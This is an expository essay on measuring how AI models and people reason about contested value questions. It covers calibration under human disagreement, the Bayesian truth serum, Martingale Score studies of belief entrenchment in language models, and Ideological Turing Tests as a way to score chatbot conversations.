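When people label data for a language model and disagree, researchers often count the majority's label as correct. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, showed that this makes the usual measure of calibration misleading. That measure, the expected calibration error, sorts a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were correct, and averages the gaps:

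$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total.

Suppose 60 per cent of people answer yes to each of 100 questions, such as whether rent caps are fair, and the majority's answer is scored as correct. A model that matches this split gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 each time. Its answer is always scored as correct, so its calibration error is $|1-0.6|=0.4$. It could reach zero error only by giving "yes" a probability of 1, which would misrepresent how divided people are.

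Baan and colleagues found the same thing in real data from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An imaginary "oracle" that reported the human proportions exactly had a calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model, had an error of 0.14, although it picked the majority's answer only 74 per cent of the time. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, then cut RoBERTa's error to 0.03.

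They proposed measuring the distance between the model's probabilities and the human proportions instead. One measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. If people split 50–30–20 between "fair", "unfair" and "it depends", and a model gives 70–20–10, the distance is $\tfrac12(0.2+0.1+0.1)=0.2$. Temperature scaling hardly helped RoBERTa on this measure. Its average distance fell from 0.26 to 0.22, and fewer of its answers matched the human proportions exactly. Another measure compares only how undecided the model is with how divided people are. A model that swapped the shares for "fair" and "unfair" would get a perfect score, so this measure would be a bad choice for political questions.

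Matching the spread of opinion rewards a model for knowing what people think, which is useful and which evaluators can check with a survey. But the spread is a poor guide to how confident anyone should be. If half a city is certain that rent caps are fair and the other half is certain that they aren't, a survey that allows one answer per person can produce the same 50–50 split as in a city where everyone is torn. The right answer would also depend on whom the evaluator surveyed, because renters and owners split differently. The spread would be an even worse target for users. A vegetarian would score better by lowering her confidence that eating meat is wrong to the share of local people who agree, and she would have to change it again if she moved abroad.

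Baan and colleagues point out that most datasets have too few answers per question to estimate their spread reliably, and that it is hard to tell real disagreement from careless labelling.

### Rewarding honest answers

Surveys of opinion have another problem, which is that people may not say what they think. Drazen Prelec proposed a remedy in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004). Each respondent gives her own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Her score is

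$$\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}+\alpha\sum_j \bar x_j\ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}.$$

Here $k$ is the answer she gave, $\bar x_k$ is the share of respondents who gave it, and $\bar y_k$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. Her own prediction for answer $j$ is $y_j$, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how much predictions count. The logarithm on the left rewards her for giving an answer that is more common than people predicted. The sum on the right penalizes bad predictions and is zero only if she predicts every share exactly.

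Suppose 40 per cent of respondents say that eating meat is wrong, and the geometric mean of the predictions was 25 per cent. Answering yes earns

$$\ln\frac{0.40}{0.25}=\ln 1.6\approx 0.47.$$

If everyone predicts that 25 per cent will answer "yes", answering "no" scores $\ln(0.60/0.75)\approx-0.22$, even though more people chose it. With $\alpha=1$, each respondent also loses about 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction.

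The scoring favours honesty because a person's own opinion is evidence of how common that opinion is. Suppose everyone knows that either 70 or 30 per cent of the city thinks eating meat is wrong, and at first considers the two equally likely. Jane, who thinks it is wrong, gives the higher figure a probability of 0.7, because she is more likely to hold that view in a city where most people do. She therefore predicts a share of $0.7(0.7)+0.3(0.3)=58$ per cent. Eric, who disagrees, predicts 42 per cent by the same reasoning. If everyone else answers honestly and 70 per cent agree with Jane, "yes" earns about 0.28 and "no" about $-0.43$. If only 30 per cent agree with her, the two scores swap. So Jane expects $0.7(0.28)-0.3(0.43)\approx 0.07$ from honestly answering "yes" and about $-0.22$ from answering "no".

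The formula rewards a sincere answer for being more common than people predicted, whether or not eating meat is wrong. If 40 per cent of a town thought the Earth was flat and people had predicted 25 per cent, every flat-earther would earn the same 0.47.

An answer that is more common than people predicted is sometimes the correct one, though. Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used this in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017). Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly say yes. Those who know the correct answer often expect others to make this mistake, so they predict that few will say no, and "no" turns out to be more common than predicted. This works because the better-informed people know about the error. On eating meat, both sides think they understand the other side's error, and an answer might be surprisingly common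 only because the people who hold it keep quiet.

According to MIT's *Bayesian truth serum*, researchers have applied the method to artistic judgements, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested it mainly by asking people which items they recognised. Some of the items did not exist, so the researchers could detect overclaiming. People whose pay depended on their truth serum score claimed to recognise fewer of these nonexistent items.

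The proof that honest answers score best assumes that people start with the same expectations about the population and differ only because of their own opinions. This is doubtful on a polarised question. Someone who has seen a poll that the other respondents haven't might know that 40 per cent will say yes when the others expect 25 per cent, and she could then score 0.47 by saying yes whatever she believes. Where the assumption roughly holds, an evaluator could use the scoring to get more honest opinions from users before and after a conversation with a chatbot, for example if they tend to agree with it out of politeness. The evaluator would still need some other way to decide which honest opinions the chatbot should encourage.

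### Why a rational reasoner can't expect to change her mind in one direction

Consistency can also be checked without an outcome. If Ana gives 0.7 to "the cap will reduce building" and 0.5 to "the cap won't reduce building", she has made a mistake whatever the builders do, because the two probabilities should add up to 1. A similar rule applies to how beliefs change over time.

Suppose the daughter who is deciding about a care home gives a probability of 0.3 to her mother having a serious fall this year. A doctor is about to test her mother's balance. The daughter thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the result will be poor, in which case she will raise her probability to 0.6. Otherwise she will lower it to 0.2. The average of her possible future beliefs is $0.25(0.6)+0.75(0.2)=0.3$, which is what she believes already. In general, if $b$ is her current probability for a hypothesis $H$,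 and $E$ is a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up, the rules of probability require that

$$b=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(H\mid \text{not }E).$$

The right-hand side is the average of the beliefs she might end up with, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Her expected change of belief is therefore zero. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale, and they call the rule the martingale property.

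A rational reasoner cannot expect her probability to move in one direction on average, because that would give her a reason to change her mind now. She can still predict which direction is more likely. The daughter's probability falls three times out of four, but the less likely rise is three times as large, so the average change is zero. People often summarise the property by saying that a rational reasoner cannot predict the direction of her next update, which is strictly too strong.

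He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measure that needs no ground truth. An evaluator records a belief before and after reasoning on many questions, then fits a straight line that predicts each change $\Delta b$ from the prior, the belief it started from. The Martingale Score is the slope of the line:

$$M=\frac{\sum_i(\Delta b_i-\overline{\Delta b})(b_i-\overline{b})}{\sum_i(b_i-\overline{b})^2}.$$

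If the martingale property holds, the average change is zero at every starting belief, so the expected slope is zero too. Suppose the priors on four questions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the updates are −0.04, −0.01, +0.02 and +0.05. The average prior is 0.5 and the average update is 0.005, so

$$M=\frac{(-0.3)(-0.045)+(-0.1)(-0.015)+(0.1)(0.015)+(0.3)(0.045)}{0.09+0.01+0.01+0.09}=\frac{0.03}{0.20}=0.15.$$

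This reasoner becomes surer of what she already thought likely and more doubtful of what she thought unlikely. He et al. call this belief entrenchment. A negative score would mean that the high probabilities she assigns tend to fall relative to the low ones, as they would if she overreacted to each new piece of information.

### Entrenchment on value questions

He and colleagues tested six models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4) on three sets of questions. The first set asked for forecasts of real events and came from the forecasting site Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post strongly held opinions and invite counterarguments. In the third, the model acted as a conference official and decided whether to accept an academic paper based on its abstract and reviews.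 The models either reasoned step by step (chain of thought) or debated a copy of themselves. With each method, they received no special instructions, instructions to think critically, or instructions to argue only for what they already believed.

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, domain and instructions had positive scores. The mean score was 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView, 0.086 on paper review and 0.037 on forecasting. Every model scored higher on r/ChangeMyView than on forecasting under each set of instructions. These scores describe single steps of reasoning, so entrenchment could build up over a long answer. Telling the models to think critically made little difference, with a mean of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no instructions. Debate seemed to reduce entrenchment, though its scores varied a lot.

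The beliefs in these calculations come from a separate judge, GPT-4o, rather than directly from the models. The judge gave a probability before seeing any of the reasoning and again after each step. The score therefore describes how the reasoning changed a reader's beliefs, which may be what matters to a developer worried about users. Other AI judges gave fairly similar ratings, with correlations of about 0.75 to 0.78, and so did two people who rated about 20 problems each (0.88 and 0.72).

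An evaluator could ask a model directly what it believes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it makes sense to say that models have beliefs. They inferred a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and used it to predict the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, the predictions were good enough for them to conclude that "belief" is a useful description.

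Developers have since replaced all six models that He and colleagues tested, and there seems to be no published repeat of the r/ChangeMyView test on newer ones. Evidence from other tasks is mixed on what a repeat would find. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger models updated on evidence more consistently with the theorem. *DERELAB* (2026) reports significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task, but an extended thinking mode suppressed the bias in one model, Qwen3-32B. That fits He and colleagues' finding that DeepSeek R1, the only one of their six models trained specifically to reason at length, was the least entrenched.

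The closest test on recent models found the opposite of entrenchment. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three other models laboratory problems, such as finding the best ingredients for a chemical reaction. The models chose a few experiments at a time, saw the results and chose again. Their Martingale Scores were negative at every stage, which Akke and colleagues interpret as overreaction to new data. The first results moved the models' beliefs about three times as much as later ones did.

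This is consistent with the earlier finding, because the two experiments differ in more than the models they tested. Akke and colleagues supplied new data at every step, whereas He and colleagues studied what happens when a model reasons without new data. A chatbot could overreact to whatever a user has just told it, yet also become more convinced of its first opinion when it reasons without new input.

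### How the Martingale Score can mislead

A model that never changes its mind has a Martingale Score of zero, because all its updates are zero. A model also scores zero if its updates are random and don't depend on its starting beliefs. Akke and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can satisfy the martingale property and still do badly at its task, or violate it and do well. On a value question, a chatbot that answers every objection with "I still think rent caps are unfair" would look perfectly rational by this measure. If a developer trained on the score alone, never updating would probably be the easiest way for the chatbot to improve.

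A related test covers the size of belief changes as well as their direction. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021), drawing on earlier work by Augenblick and Rabin, explains that a Bayesian's expected squared change of belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If the uncertainty of a belief $b$ is $b(1-b)$, the daughter's expected squared change is $0.25(0.3)^2+0.75(0.1)^2=0.03$. Her uncertainty starts at $0.3(0.7)=0.21$ and falls on average to $0.25(0.24)+0.75(0.16)=0.18$, which is also a change of 0.03. A person whose opinions swing wildly without settling would fail this test, but someone who never updates passes it, since both quantities are zero.

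An evaluator testing for stubbornness has to present something that should change the reasoner's mind. For the factual parts of a question, she can supply evidence, such as a good study of what happened to construction in a similar city. For the value part, she would first have to decide which arguments should change the reasoner's mind.

Errors in measuring the prior cause a different problem. If an evaluator happens to record a belief too high before the conversation, the next measurement will probably be lower even if nothing has changed. Akke and colleagues show that for a rational reasoner whose beliefs have variance $V$, measured with independent errors of variance $\sigma^2$, the slope tends toward

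$$\frac{-\sigma^2}{V+\sigma^2}.$$

If $V$ is 0.04 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.01, a perfectly rational person gets a score of −0.2. In a simulation with a rational agent, Akke and colleagues measured a slope of about −0.035, which their correction brought back to roughly zero. The correction uses the belief measured one step earlier, $b_{t-1}$, whose error has nothing to do with the errors in the current change:

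$$\tilde M=\frac{\text{Cov}(\Delta b_t,\,b_{t-1})}{\text{Cov}(b_t,\,b_{t-1})}.$$

Their finding of overreaction remained after the correction. Errors of this kind push the score down, so they can't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, and may have hidden some entrenchment. They matter a great deal for anyone who applies the measure to people, whose ratings on a 0 to 100 scale are noisy. Suppose conversations with a chatbot entrench users, with a true slope of 0.05. With the same variances as before, the measured slope would be $(0.05\times0.04-0.01)/0.05=-0.16$, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that users overreact to the chatbot. She could apply the correction by adding an earlier round of the same questions, some time before the conversation.

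A positive score also has more than one explanation, since it can reflect either entrenchment or initial underconfidence. The martingale property holds under the reasoner's *own* probabilities, which may not match how often claims turn out to be true. Suppose a cautious person gives 0.7 to each of 100 claims, of which 80 are true, and 0.3 to each of another 100, of which 20 are true. When she learns the answers, her beliefs about the first group rise by 0.1 on average and her beliefs about the second fall by 0.1. Her Martingale Score is 0.5, which looks like severe entrenchment, although she updated correctly on everything she learned and her only fault was being underconfident at the start. A model that hedges in its first sentence and then reasons toward a firmer and better answer would get a positive score for the same reason.

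Some of He and colleagues' results are difficult to interpret. The three negative chain-of-thought scores all came from paper review, from models told to argue only for their existing belief. Those instructions should produce the most entrenchment. Yet the scores for GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 were significantly below zero (−0.086 and −0.149), which on the usual reading would mean that the models gave too much weight to the other side. Perhaps the judge found the one-sided reasoning unconvincing and moved away from the belief it defended. If so, the score measured the judge's reaction rather than the model's open-mindedness.

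### Whether weighing a moral argument is updating on evidence

The daughter's probability changed because she learned the result of a balance test, but in He and colleagues' experiments, the models received no new evidence while they reasoned. An ideal Bayesian already knows everything that follows from her beliefs, so she would never change her mind just by thinking. Real people do, and moral arguments often change minds this way. If someone asks the son whether he would accept his own reasoning if his daughter one day used it about him, he may reconsider, even though he has learned nothing new about care homes or falls.

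It still seems reasonable to apply something like the martingale property to him. If there is a correct answer about what he owes his mother, he can be unsure of it as he might be of a difficult sum, and an argument can be evidence about it. If he expects that listening properly to his sister's side would, on average, lower his confidence, he already has a reason to be less confident. Someone who always ends up more convinced of his first opinion after thinking it over should suspect that he is only repeating it to himself.

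The property applies less naturally if moral claims aren't true or false, because a conviction with a strength of 0.7 then isn't a probability of anything. The judge in He and colleagues' experiments had to estimate the probability of an option "being the correct answer". That estimate makes sense for an election forecast, but its meaning for a post on r/ChangeMyView depends on which view of moral truth is right. The difference between the r/ChangeMyView and forecasting scores could reflect worse reasoning about values, or it could be partly due to the judge using the scale differently when there is nothing to predict.

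Even if moral claims have correct answers, someone can foresee changing their mind without having a reason to change it now. Eric might know that a harrowing film about slaughterhouses would turn him against meat for a week. He should give that some weight today if he thinks the film would teach him something, but he can ignore it if he thinks the film would only upset him. The martingale property applies only to changes that he regards as learning, and people also disagree about whether being swayed by a moving film or a clever argument counts as learning.

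### Carrying a method over from questions that have answers

He and colleagues justify using their Martingale Score on value questions with evidence from forecasting questions, which do have answers. Models and instructions with Martingale Scores further from zero also tended to have worse Brier scores, even after the researchers controlled for differences such as the choice of model. They conclude that the Martingale Score is a useful proxy for how well a model seeks the truth, including on questions where nobody can check the answer.

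The evidence for this is fairly thin. In the chain-of-thought forecasts, a Martingale Score of zero corresponded to a Brier score slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would get by always saying 50 per cent, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 corresponded to one slightly worse. Nobody knows whether the measure would also distinguish good forecasters from excellent ones.

The link was also absent in paper review, the only other domain where He and colleagues had outcomes to compare with. They suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to be a good standard. That is plausible, since in an experiment at another conference, the decisions of two committees that judged the same papers had a correlation of only 0.58. But paper review is closer to a value question than forecasting is, because reviewers have to decide what makes research good. The data can't show whether the link was absent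 because the decisions were too noisy or because entrenchment doesn't harm this kind of judgement in the same way.

A more direct approach would borrow from Weaver and Prelec, who didn't need to know which items people really recognised in general because they had planted some that didn't exist. A researcher could similarly plant a false statistic or an obvious fallacy in a discussion of rent caps, and see whether models with high Martingale Scores are more likely to accept it when it supports their first opinion. She could also plant a sound factual correction that counts against that opinion, and see whether those models are more likely to reject it. Both tests would examine reasoning about a value question rather than forecasting, but neither would score the final verdict on rent caps. He et al. propose looking for other consequences of entrenchment in domains without answers. Until someone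 finds them, a high score on a value question is mainly a reason to read the model's reasoning and see whether it ignored one side.

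## Whether people can state the other side's view as its holders would

People who oppose a rent cap can tell whether Ana, who supports one, has explained their reasons correctly. In an Ideological Turing Test, they judge whether she could pass for one of them. If a developer adopts this as a target, a conversation with a chatbot succeeds when it makes Ana better at explaining their view as they would, whether or not she changes her mind about the cap.

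### From hawks and doves to a chat room

In 1972, during the Vietnam War, the psychologists Dawes, Singer and Lemons ran an early test of whether people can state the other side's view. They asked students who supported the war ("hawks") and students who opposed it ("doves") to write statements that a typical hawk on campus would endorse, and others that a typical dove would. Other hawks then said whether they agreed with the hawk statements, and other doves did the same for the dove statements. According to a summary that the economist Bryan Caplan quoted on Econlib in 2013, hawks rejected as too extreme 16 of the 40 hawk statements written by doves and 11 of the 40 written by other hawks. Doves rejected 9 of the 40 dove statements written by hawks and 8 of the 40 written by other doves. So both sides exaggerated the other's views a little, the doves more than the hawks.

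Caplan had given the test its name two years earlier. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think. Caplan, a libertarian, proposed a way to test this claim on Econlib (2011). He would enter a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, and whoever fooled more voters would win. Caplan added that the test should compare people of the same kind, such as economists with economists.

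He considered passing the test a symptom of "objectivity and wisdom". He also argued that a position is more likely to be correct if nearly everyone who can explain it correctly ends up accepting it. Such evidence would be useful on value questions that have no agreed answer, but it is weak. Most people who can explain veganism well are probably vegans, and many of them may have learned the arguments after they stopped eating meat.

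The judges must not know who wrote each argument. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) describes a libertarian blogger's attempt to argue like a liberal. More readers thought he had failed than succeeded, but they knew he was a libertarian and were wary.

### Where to set the pass mark

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) turned the idea into a measure that other researchers can reuse. They recruited 600 people in the UK, with 100 on each side of the debates over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccination and veganism. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, from 1 to 7. Ten raters from each side judged every reason, without knowing which side its writer was on.

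Brand and colleagues used two criteria for deciding whether an imitation passes. Under the absolute criterion, it passes if a rater who holds the imitated view answers "agree" or "strongly agree" (6 or 7). Under the relative criterion, it passes if its rating is at least as high as the average rating that side gave its own members' reasons, rounded to the nearest whole point. All ratings in the table come from people who hold the imitated view.

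| Writers | View they imitated | Mean rating of imitations | Mean rating of genuine reasons | Pass, absolute | Pass, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Against veganism | 4.46 | 4.49 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | For veganism | 5.81 | 6.00 | 71% | 71% |
| Against vaccination | For vaccination | 5.21 | 5.96 | 54% | 54% |
| For vaccination | Against vaccination | 5.00 | 5.57 | 49% | 54% |
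| Leavers | Remain | 4.88 | 5.12 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers | Leave | 4.97 | 5.23 | 44% | 66% |

Once Brand and colleagues allowed for differences between individual writers, raters and reasons, neither side of any issue was clearly better at understanding the other by the relative criterion. Vegans seem far worse at understanding non-vegans than the reverse by the absolute criterion, but that criterion is unfair to them. Non-vegans were lukewarm about their own side's reasons too, so a vegan who imitated them perfectly would still have failed most of the time. The relative criterion corrects for this. The study also found no sign that minorities such as vegans do better, which Brand and colleagues had thought they might because they hear the majority's view all the time.

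The relative criterion also has a problem, because it rounds the average rating to set the pass mark. The non-vegans' average of 4.49 rounds down to 4, the point labelled "neither agree nor disagree", so a vegan's imitation could pass without the rater agreeing with it. If the average had been 4.50, the mark would have been 5, and the vegans' pass rate would have been between 32 and 71 per cent. The two rates for supporters of vaccination should be identical, because 5.57 rounds to 6, so one of them may contain a small error. The difference between the mean ratings of imitators and real holders of a view is a better guide than either pass rate. Vegans came within 0.03 points of real non-vegans. The widest gap was 0.75 points, for opponents of vaccination imitating its supporters.

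People who passed tended to view their opponents more kindly, but the size of the difference depended on the criterion. On Brexit, 41 per cent of those who passed denied that their opponents were ignorant, compared with 38 per cent of those who failed. On veganism, 70 per cent of those who passed by the absolute criterion denied that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44 per cent of those who failed. The figures were 58 and 56 per cent by the relative criterion. The gap was probably large under the absolute criterion because far more non-vegans than vegans passed by it, and vegans have more reason to think the other side immoral. Brand and colleagues had no such ratings for vaccination. They also did not find that people were more likely to pass if they said they often read about an issue or often discussed it with people who disagreed.

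### When both parties already pass

In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, published in Experimental History, Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols describe a test closer to Caplan's, in which judges had to spot the impostors. In 2019 they had 902 American Democrats and Republicans write at least 100 words beginning either "I'm a Republican because" or "I'm a Democrat because". They assigned each person's prompt at random, so about half the writers had to pretend, and they promised a bonus to anyone whom most readers believed. Another 746 people each read 16 statements and guessed which were real, with up to $4 for correct guesses.

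The researchers scored the readers with a measure called d-prime, which separates skill from trust. If $H$ is the share of real statements that readers call real, and $F$ is the share of fake statements that they call real, then

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),$$

where $z$ converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reader who calls 70 per cent of the real statements real, and 50 per cent of the fake ones, scores about 0.52. If she believes 70 per cent of both kinds she scores zero, because her trust has nothing to do with who is lying.

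Readers from both parties scored around zero. They believed too many statements, and they were no better at judging statements from their own party than from the other. The fake statements sounded as partisan as the real ones. Strong partisans were as good at pretending as weak ones, and few other characteristics of the writers made a difference.

In the British results, by contrast, genuine reasons got slightly higher ratings than imitations in all six comparisons. A small difference may show up in average ratings but not be enough for a reader to tell whether any one writer was genuine. A statistical model trained on the American statements could distinguish real from fake about 70 per cent of the time, so the imitations did differ from the real statements in ways that human readers missed.

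Mastroianni and colleagues conclude that America's political trouble isn't simply a misunderstanding. For an AI developer, this version of the test is nearly useless as a target, because people in both parties who posed as members of the other already did as well as real members. Even an excellent chatbot could not raise their scores. Most Americans have heard for years what each party stands for, and writing 100 words requires little more than that.

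People have more room to improve on questions they hear less about. Mastroianni and colleagues mention an experiment by Mike Yeomans in which people were bad at pretending to support or oppose Obamacare, the 2010 US health care law. Ana may know that landlords dislike rent caps without knowing why an economist who owns no property would oppose one. A harder format, such as a longer text or an hour of questions of the kind Caplan wanted, would also leave more room for improvement, although Mastroianni and colleagues point out that people might struggle to sound convincing at that length even about their own beliefs.

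### Why understanding might matter without agreement

Suppose a chatbot taught Ana to explain the case against rent caps, and she still supported one. Many philosophers hold that truth is the only basic epistemic good, so her new understanding would count only if it led her to more true beliefs. Hannon (2020), in *Empathetic Understanding and Deliberative Democracy*, argues that political discussion is valuable partly because it helps people understand each other, and that this is an epistemic good whose main goal isn't truth. He accepts much of the evidence that talking about politics often makes people more extreme and that they reason badly when an issue threatens their identity, so discussion would often fail if its only purpose were to make people's beliefs more accurate.

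Hannon means what German thinkers called *Verstehen*, which is understanding an action from the point of view of the person who does it. A political scientist might predict from someone's age and postcode that he would vote for Brexit, and still not see why anyone would want to. Hannon thinks that people who lack this understanding come to regard their opponents as stupid or wicked, which makes it hard to cooperate with them. This practical argument applies even if neither side changes its mind. The daughter who wants her mother to move to a care home has to go on making decisions with her brother afterwards, and that will be easier if each knows what the other was worried about.

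Hannon's goal can be met without answering the value question, but it still depends on facts. If the daughter decides that her brother is only protecting his inheritance, when he is really keeping a promise to their mother, she has misunderstood him. He can correct her, which makes the goal usable as a target.

Some theorists doubt that empathy is the right thing to aim for. Mary Scudder argues that democracy depends on citizens listening to each other and considering fairly what they hear, and she criticises other theorists' emphasis on imagining another person's perspective. Sodoma and Sharp (2025), in *Beyond Dichotomies*, reply that empathy can help a listener understand another person's point of view, though they accept that it has limits and that listening without it is sometimes better. The dispute matters for chatbots because Ana could learn the case against rent caps entirely from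 a machine and pass the test without listening to any landlords.

People can also understand a view without goodwill toward those who hold it. Mastroianni and colleagues describe Ron Stallworth, a Black police officer in Colorado Springs who joined the Ku Klux Klan in 1978 by posing as a white supremacist over the telephone, while a white colleague went to the meetings. By the end, the local chapter wanted Stallworth to lead it. He must have understood its members well, and he used that understanding to investigate them.

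### Arguing the other side as an exercise

Two groups of researchers have used the test, or something like it, to change how people feel about opponents. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) had 203 students argue about issues such as abortion law, either in an anonymous online debate or in writing. They randomly assigned each student to defend either their own view or the opposite one. Judges then picked the best argument and guessed who was pretending. To win, a participant had to have the best argument and seem sincere. Before the exercise, just after it and about four weeks later, participants stated their own position and rated how warmly they felt toward someone who disagreed with them on the issue.

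People who wrote for the opposite side became warmer by 0.45 standard deviations at first but had no detectable gain four weeks later. Those who debated for the opposite side gained 0.26 at first and 0.37 by the follow-up. Gamba and colleagues infer that debate makes the benefit last. This is doubtful because they did not randomly assign people to debate or writing, but ran the debates first and the writing sessions later, with only 25 and 27 people in the two writing groups. Also, people who debated for the opposite side were not detectably warmer at the follow-up than people who debated for their own. The estimated advantage was 0.21, with a confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.56, so the lasting gain may have come from talking to an opponent rather than from switching sides.

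The exercise changed opinions more than feelings. People who wrote for the opposite side moved 0.91 standard deviations toward it or toward the middle, and the debaters moved 0.61 (the abstract gives 0.51). Most of this change persisted at the follow-up. A developer who wants a chatbot to improve understanding without changing opinions should therefore hesitate before having it ask users to argue for the other side. Gamba and colleagues also found no reliable evidence that people who convinced the judges changed more than those who didn't, although the estimates were imprecise.

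In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) replaced the human opponent with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They randomly assigned 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting. Of these, 469 argued with the chatbot, typically for about 16 minutes, and 58 wrote an essay alone. The chatbot always took the other side, so people who defended their own view heard the case against it, while people who argued against their own view heard the chatbot defend it.

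Zhu and colleagues had expected that arguing against one's own view would do more good, as it had in classroom debates, but polarization fell 0.21 standard deviations further among people who argued for their own side. The study measured polarization as the difference between how people rated those who shared their view and those who opposed it. People who argued for their own side also moved further toward the opposing position. A mediation analysis attributed about 15 per cent of their extra reduction in polarization to that change of opinion, so most of it seems to have had some other source. People who argued against their own view with the chatbot reported less understanding of the other side than people who did so alone in an essay, though this gap was smaller with a collaborative chatbot than with a combative one. The researchers suggest that hearing a chatbot argue eloquently for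 their real opinion discouraged people from reconsidering it.

Neither arrangement had a clear lasting benefit. Two weeks later, the drop in polarization among participants who had argued their own side had disappeared, but the second session began with a new issue, so the two measurements are hard to compare. Participants who had argued against their own view reported being slightly more willing to take others' perspectives than at the end of the first session. However, Zhu and colleagues hadn't planned that analysis, and they had only ten essay writers for comparison. Also, 17.3 per cent of those who were supposed to argue against their own view with the chatbot never did.

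None of these outcomes is a score on the Ideological Turing Test. Gamba and colleagues could not tell whether anyone improved, because their judges assessed only one performance per person. Zhu and colleagues relied on questionnaires about empathy. Brand and colleagues distrust such questionnaires because few people will describe themselves as closed-minded, which is why they built their test.

### What can pass without understanding

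A stereotype can pass the test if it isn't too crude. The Vietnam-era students rejected statements that were too extreme, which suggests that crude caricatures fail, but a bland summary of what everyone knows about a group may do well. Brand and colleagues designed their test to favour common reasons over good ones, because they wanted to know whether people were familiar with the reasons their opponents really give. That aim is defensible, but it means a vegan could pass by writing "I like the taste of meat" without any idea how a thoughtful person could believe that killing animals for food is right.

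The agreement ratings are also a weak test because non-vegans gave reasons for veganism an average of 4.55, slightly above the 4.49 they gave their own side's reasons. A vegan who misread the instructions and defended veganism would probably have passed as a non-vegan about as often as one who did the task properly. Mastroianni and colleagues avoided this problem by asking raters whether the writer really held the view.

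The test can also miss a writer's contempt for the other side. Before the ratings began, Brand and colleagues put every reason into the first person and removed the insults. One writer had called opponents of vaccination "idiots" who think they will become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me." The editing kept the test blind, and the researchers wanted to measure content rather than tone. But someone who can't describe her opponents without insulting them lacks part of what Hannon means by understanding.

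Fluent imitation is a bigger problem now that software can supply it. Mastroianni and colleagues collected their statements before ChatGPT existed, but a participant today could ask a chatbot for 100 words in the voice of a Republican and paste them in. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) describes the original test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, and reports that language models pass it. If the test is meant to show what someone learned from talking to a chatbot, copying would invalidate it, because the test would be assessing the chatbot's writing. Memorising is a milder form of the same problem. If Ana repeats three sentences that the chatbot gave her ten minutes ago, she may have learned very little.

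Finally, the evaluator has to decide which opponents should judge whether a statement represents their side. Opponents of rent caps include landlords who would lose income, economists who expect less building, and libertarians who think the city has no right to interfere. A statement that convinces the landlords might seem like a parody to the economists. One reader of Caplan's 2013 post suggested that people who seem to exaggerate an opposing view may be accurately describing a different group from the one judging them. Recruiting whoever answers "against" in a survey favours the most common kind of opponent, while choosing the most thoughtful opponents requires the evaluator to decide who is thoughtful. The choice is easy only in private disputes. For example, if the son wants to know whether he has understood why his sister favours the care home, she is the judge.

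### Scoring a conversation with a chatbot

Brand and colleagues suggest using their task to test whether an intervention helps people take another perspective, and an evaluator could adapt it to test a chatbot. Ana, who supports a rent cap, first writes the case against it in a few hundred words, without notes or AI. She then talks to the chatbot about the cap and writes the case again under the same conditions, preferably a week later. A control group does the same but talks to the chatbot about an unrelated topic, because people may improve just by writing twice. Opponents of the cap then rate all the texts, mixed with some that other opponents wrote sincerely. The raters don't know who wrote each text or whether it came before or after a conversation. Developers also apply the test to a model's own account of a view, which is a separate use.

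If $B$ and $A$ are the average ratings before and after, the chatbot's effect is

$$(A_{\text{chat}}-B_{\text{chat}})-(A_{\text{control}}-B_{\text{control}}).$$

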